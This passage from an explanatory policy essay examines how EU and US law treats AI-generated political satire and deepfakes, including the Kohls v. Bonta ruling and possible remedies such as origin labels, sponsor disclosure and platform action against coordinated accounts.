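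The Commission defines satire as criticism through humour, which fits flattering content less well. A soft fake of a candidate singing criticises nobody, so its makers would have to argue instead that the clip is evidently creative or fictional.

The law also reaches fewer people than its wording might suggest. People who only share someone else's clip don't have to label it, according to the law firm William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*. A candidate who reposted fan-made videos, as Spencer Pratt did in Los Angeles, would probably not have to label them. Private hobbyists are also exempt, but the Commission reads that exemption narrowly. William Fry gives the example of a deepfake of a local politician, shared on social media to criticise the politician's decisions, which may seem exempt at first but might not be.

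Independent experts drew up a voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June, which the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) presents as a set of practical steps for complying with the Act. According to Munch, companies that sign the code agree to use icons or labels that people notice under normal conditions, and to disclose satirical deepfakes without spoiling them.

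A label does not make an unlawful clip lawful. A satirist in Europe must still follow data protection law and any national rules that protect a person's face and voice. Those rules could constrain a realistic deep roast more than Article 50(4) does. The label is a small burden on the satirist, but it gives viewers little protection because naming AI as the author barely reduces persuasion.

### American election law

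The United States has essentially no federal law on political deepfakes, as Axios notes. At least 29 states restrict AI in campaign adverts, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). Most of these laws require a label when an advert shows a candidate doing or saying something they didn't. Many states have looser rules for clear satire.

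Many of the restrictions start only 60 or 90 days before an election. Blakeman posted the drug advert on 1 September, 63 days before the vote, so a 90-day restriction would have covered it but a 60-day one would not. Many laws also apply only when the maker means to harm a candidate. This excludes most soft fakes, and intent is hard to prove. FiftyPlusOne notes that Pratt shared AI videos without labels, and that California requires disclosure only if such videos are intended to harm a candidate or deceive voters.

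In June 2026 Citizens for Sanity, a group aligned with Trump, announced that it would spend at least $100,000 to show an advert in Texas in which an AI-made Talarico, wearing a dress, sings a parody of "My Favorite Things" that praises gender transitions for minors. Viewers are unlikely to think that Talarico recorded the song, but some may well think that he holds the views in it. A satire exemption based on how obvious the parody is would protect the implied claim about his views as well as the song.

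California tried to regulate satire directly, and a federal court stopped it. On 17 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on deceptive election content. AB 2655 required online platforms to remove it. AB 2839 banned people from knowingly and maliciously distributing materially deceptive election content in the 120 days before an election and, in some cases, the 60 days after it, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. Anyone who received such content could sue for damages. *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (Spoto, 2025) reports that AB 2839 exempted satire and parody only if the post carried a label.

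In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who posts political comedy as "Mr Reagan", published a video titled "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY". It put an altered version of Harris's voice into her own campaign advert, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2024). California Governor Gavin Newsom said that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal". Kohls sued the day Newsom signed AB 2839, the state's law on deceptive election media, and the *Babylon Bee* also challenged the law.

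The court temporarily blocked AB 2839 in October 2024 and ruled against both laws in August 2025. It held that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. On 29 August, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge Mendez (2025) found AB 2839 unconstitutional and granted the plaintiffs summary judgment against it. The Washington Times (2025) reports that he accepted that deepfakes arguably pose significant risks to elections, but ruled that the government "may not dictate the canon of comedy".

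California appealed on 19 September 2025. According to *Kohls v. Bonta*, published by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the state filed its opening brief in January 2026 and the plaintiffs answered in March. The plaintiffs defend the ruling on Section 230 and also argue that AB 2655 violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech by singling out political content. If the appeal court agreed on both points, a new law aimed at platforms would be hard to write. A law aimed at the people who make clips would avoid the Section 230 problem but would still have to comply with the First Amendment.

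California had a reasonable case for requiring a label. Kohls's video copied a real advert and a real voice, and the word "parody" was in the title, which a repost can easily leave out. A label inside the video would stay with it when reposted. A label is also a much smaller burden than a ban, and the requirement would have mattered mainly for realistic parodies, because the law covered only content that a reasonable person could take for an authentic recording.

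The case against it is stronger on enforcement. Comedians would have had to predict what a court would think a reasonable person believes, and any offended viewer could have sued them during the months when political jokes matter most. Many would have kept quiet to avoid the risk. Having to announce a joke also changes it, because deadpan parody relies on a moment of uncertainty.

A 2026 dispute in New York has tested the limits of the state's exemption for satire. Axios reports that state Democrats asked election officials to investigate an AI advert from the Republican campaign for governor because it lacked a "materially deceptive" label. The Republican candidate replied that it was satire. That defense is convincing for a mock drug advert, but much less so for a cartoon in which realistic voices speak invented sentences.

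The exemption applies equally to a comedian and a rival candidate who mock the same governor. If a state let officials separate sincere satirists from cynical ones, politicians would decide which jokes about politicians are legitimate. An exemption that some propagandists abuse seems less dangerous, as long as it protects the mockery and not every factual claim that comes with it.

### Would other rules work better?

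Origin labels are the most popular proposal. Using the C2PA standard, AI tools can attach a record of how they made a file, which platforms can read and use to label it. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, is concerned by reports that Meta applies the standard inconsistently, even to content from its own AI tools. Better enforcement would help with realistic doubles but add little to a Lego cartoon. Viewers of the town hall would learn that a machine made the voices, but not that somebody invented the words.

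Labels may make viewers a little warier. FiftyPlusOne cites research for the American Association of Political Consultants' foundation in which disclaimers made voters more distrustful of a video. A neutral labelling rule would also affect Republicans more than Democrats, which would encourage Republicans to call it censorship. Republican-affiliated groups ran most of the AI adverts in the 2026 midterms, and 20 per cent of Republican consultants thought it ethical to produce a campaign advert entirely with AI and not disclose it, compared with 11 per cent of Democrats and 6 per cent of nonpartisan consultants.

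Sponsor disclosure, which would tell viewers who paid for a clip, seems more useful for satire, since a warning about motive protected people in Orchinik and Rand's experiments. Current rules don't reliably ensure it. TikTok's disclosure setting covers people promoting a product, brand or business, which doesn't plainly include a group selling cartoons to a government. A rule could require disclosure only of payment, so unpaid satirists could stay anonymous, including those who would be in danger if their government identified them. But Explosive Media denied government ties before admitting to them, and American and European regulators can't easily fine a studio in Tehran.

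Action against coordinated accounts targets the bulk distribution that makes slopaganda different from a single joke. X already bans people from running several accounts that post substantially similar content, and Meta bans fake accounts and coordinated deception. Violations are hard to prove because X also lets people coordinate openly in support of a cause, so the platform has to know whether twenty accounts sharing the same Lego videos belong to twenty enthusiasts or to one person posing as them. ISD, which had only public data, could not establish whether a state ran the pro-Iran networks it studied. Platforms can see login records and devices, so they are much better placed to find out.

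| Case | Origin label | Sponsor disclosure | Action against coordinated accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blakeman's drug advert | Adds little, since the fakery is obvious | Adds nothing, since his name is on it | Does not apply |
| Town-hall cartoon with copied voices | Reveals the AI voices but not the invented words | Adds nothing | Does not apply |
| Fan-made videos for Pratt | Adds little | Adds nothing if nobody paid | Applies only if the fans are fake |
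| Explosive Media's Lego-style videos | Adds little | Reveals the state's purchases, if the group complies | Applies only to disguised or duplicate accounts |
| Pro-Iran networks on X | Covers the AI clips but not the text posts | Depends on finding the operators | Fits well, if one operator controls many accounts |

None of these proposals includes the simplest remedy for the town-hall cartoon, an on-screen line stating that the politicians never said these words. The line would leave the joke intact and address the only part of the clip that could mislead a viewer. A court might still object if the state required it, but a platform could do so without raising the same constitutional problem.

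Platforms can also withhold payments from creators. In March 2026 X announced that it would stop paying creators who post AI-generated war videos without a label, according to 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage* (2026). Repeat offenders lose their payments permanently. X finds these videos through hidden data that AI tools leave in the file or through any Community Note on the post. The second method could catch satirists by mistake, because a contributor may add a note to explain that a clip is a joke. The rule doesn't deter governments or campaigns, which pay to be seen and don't need a share of the advertising revenue.
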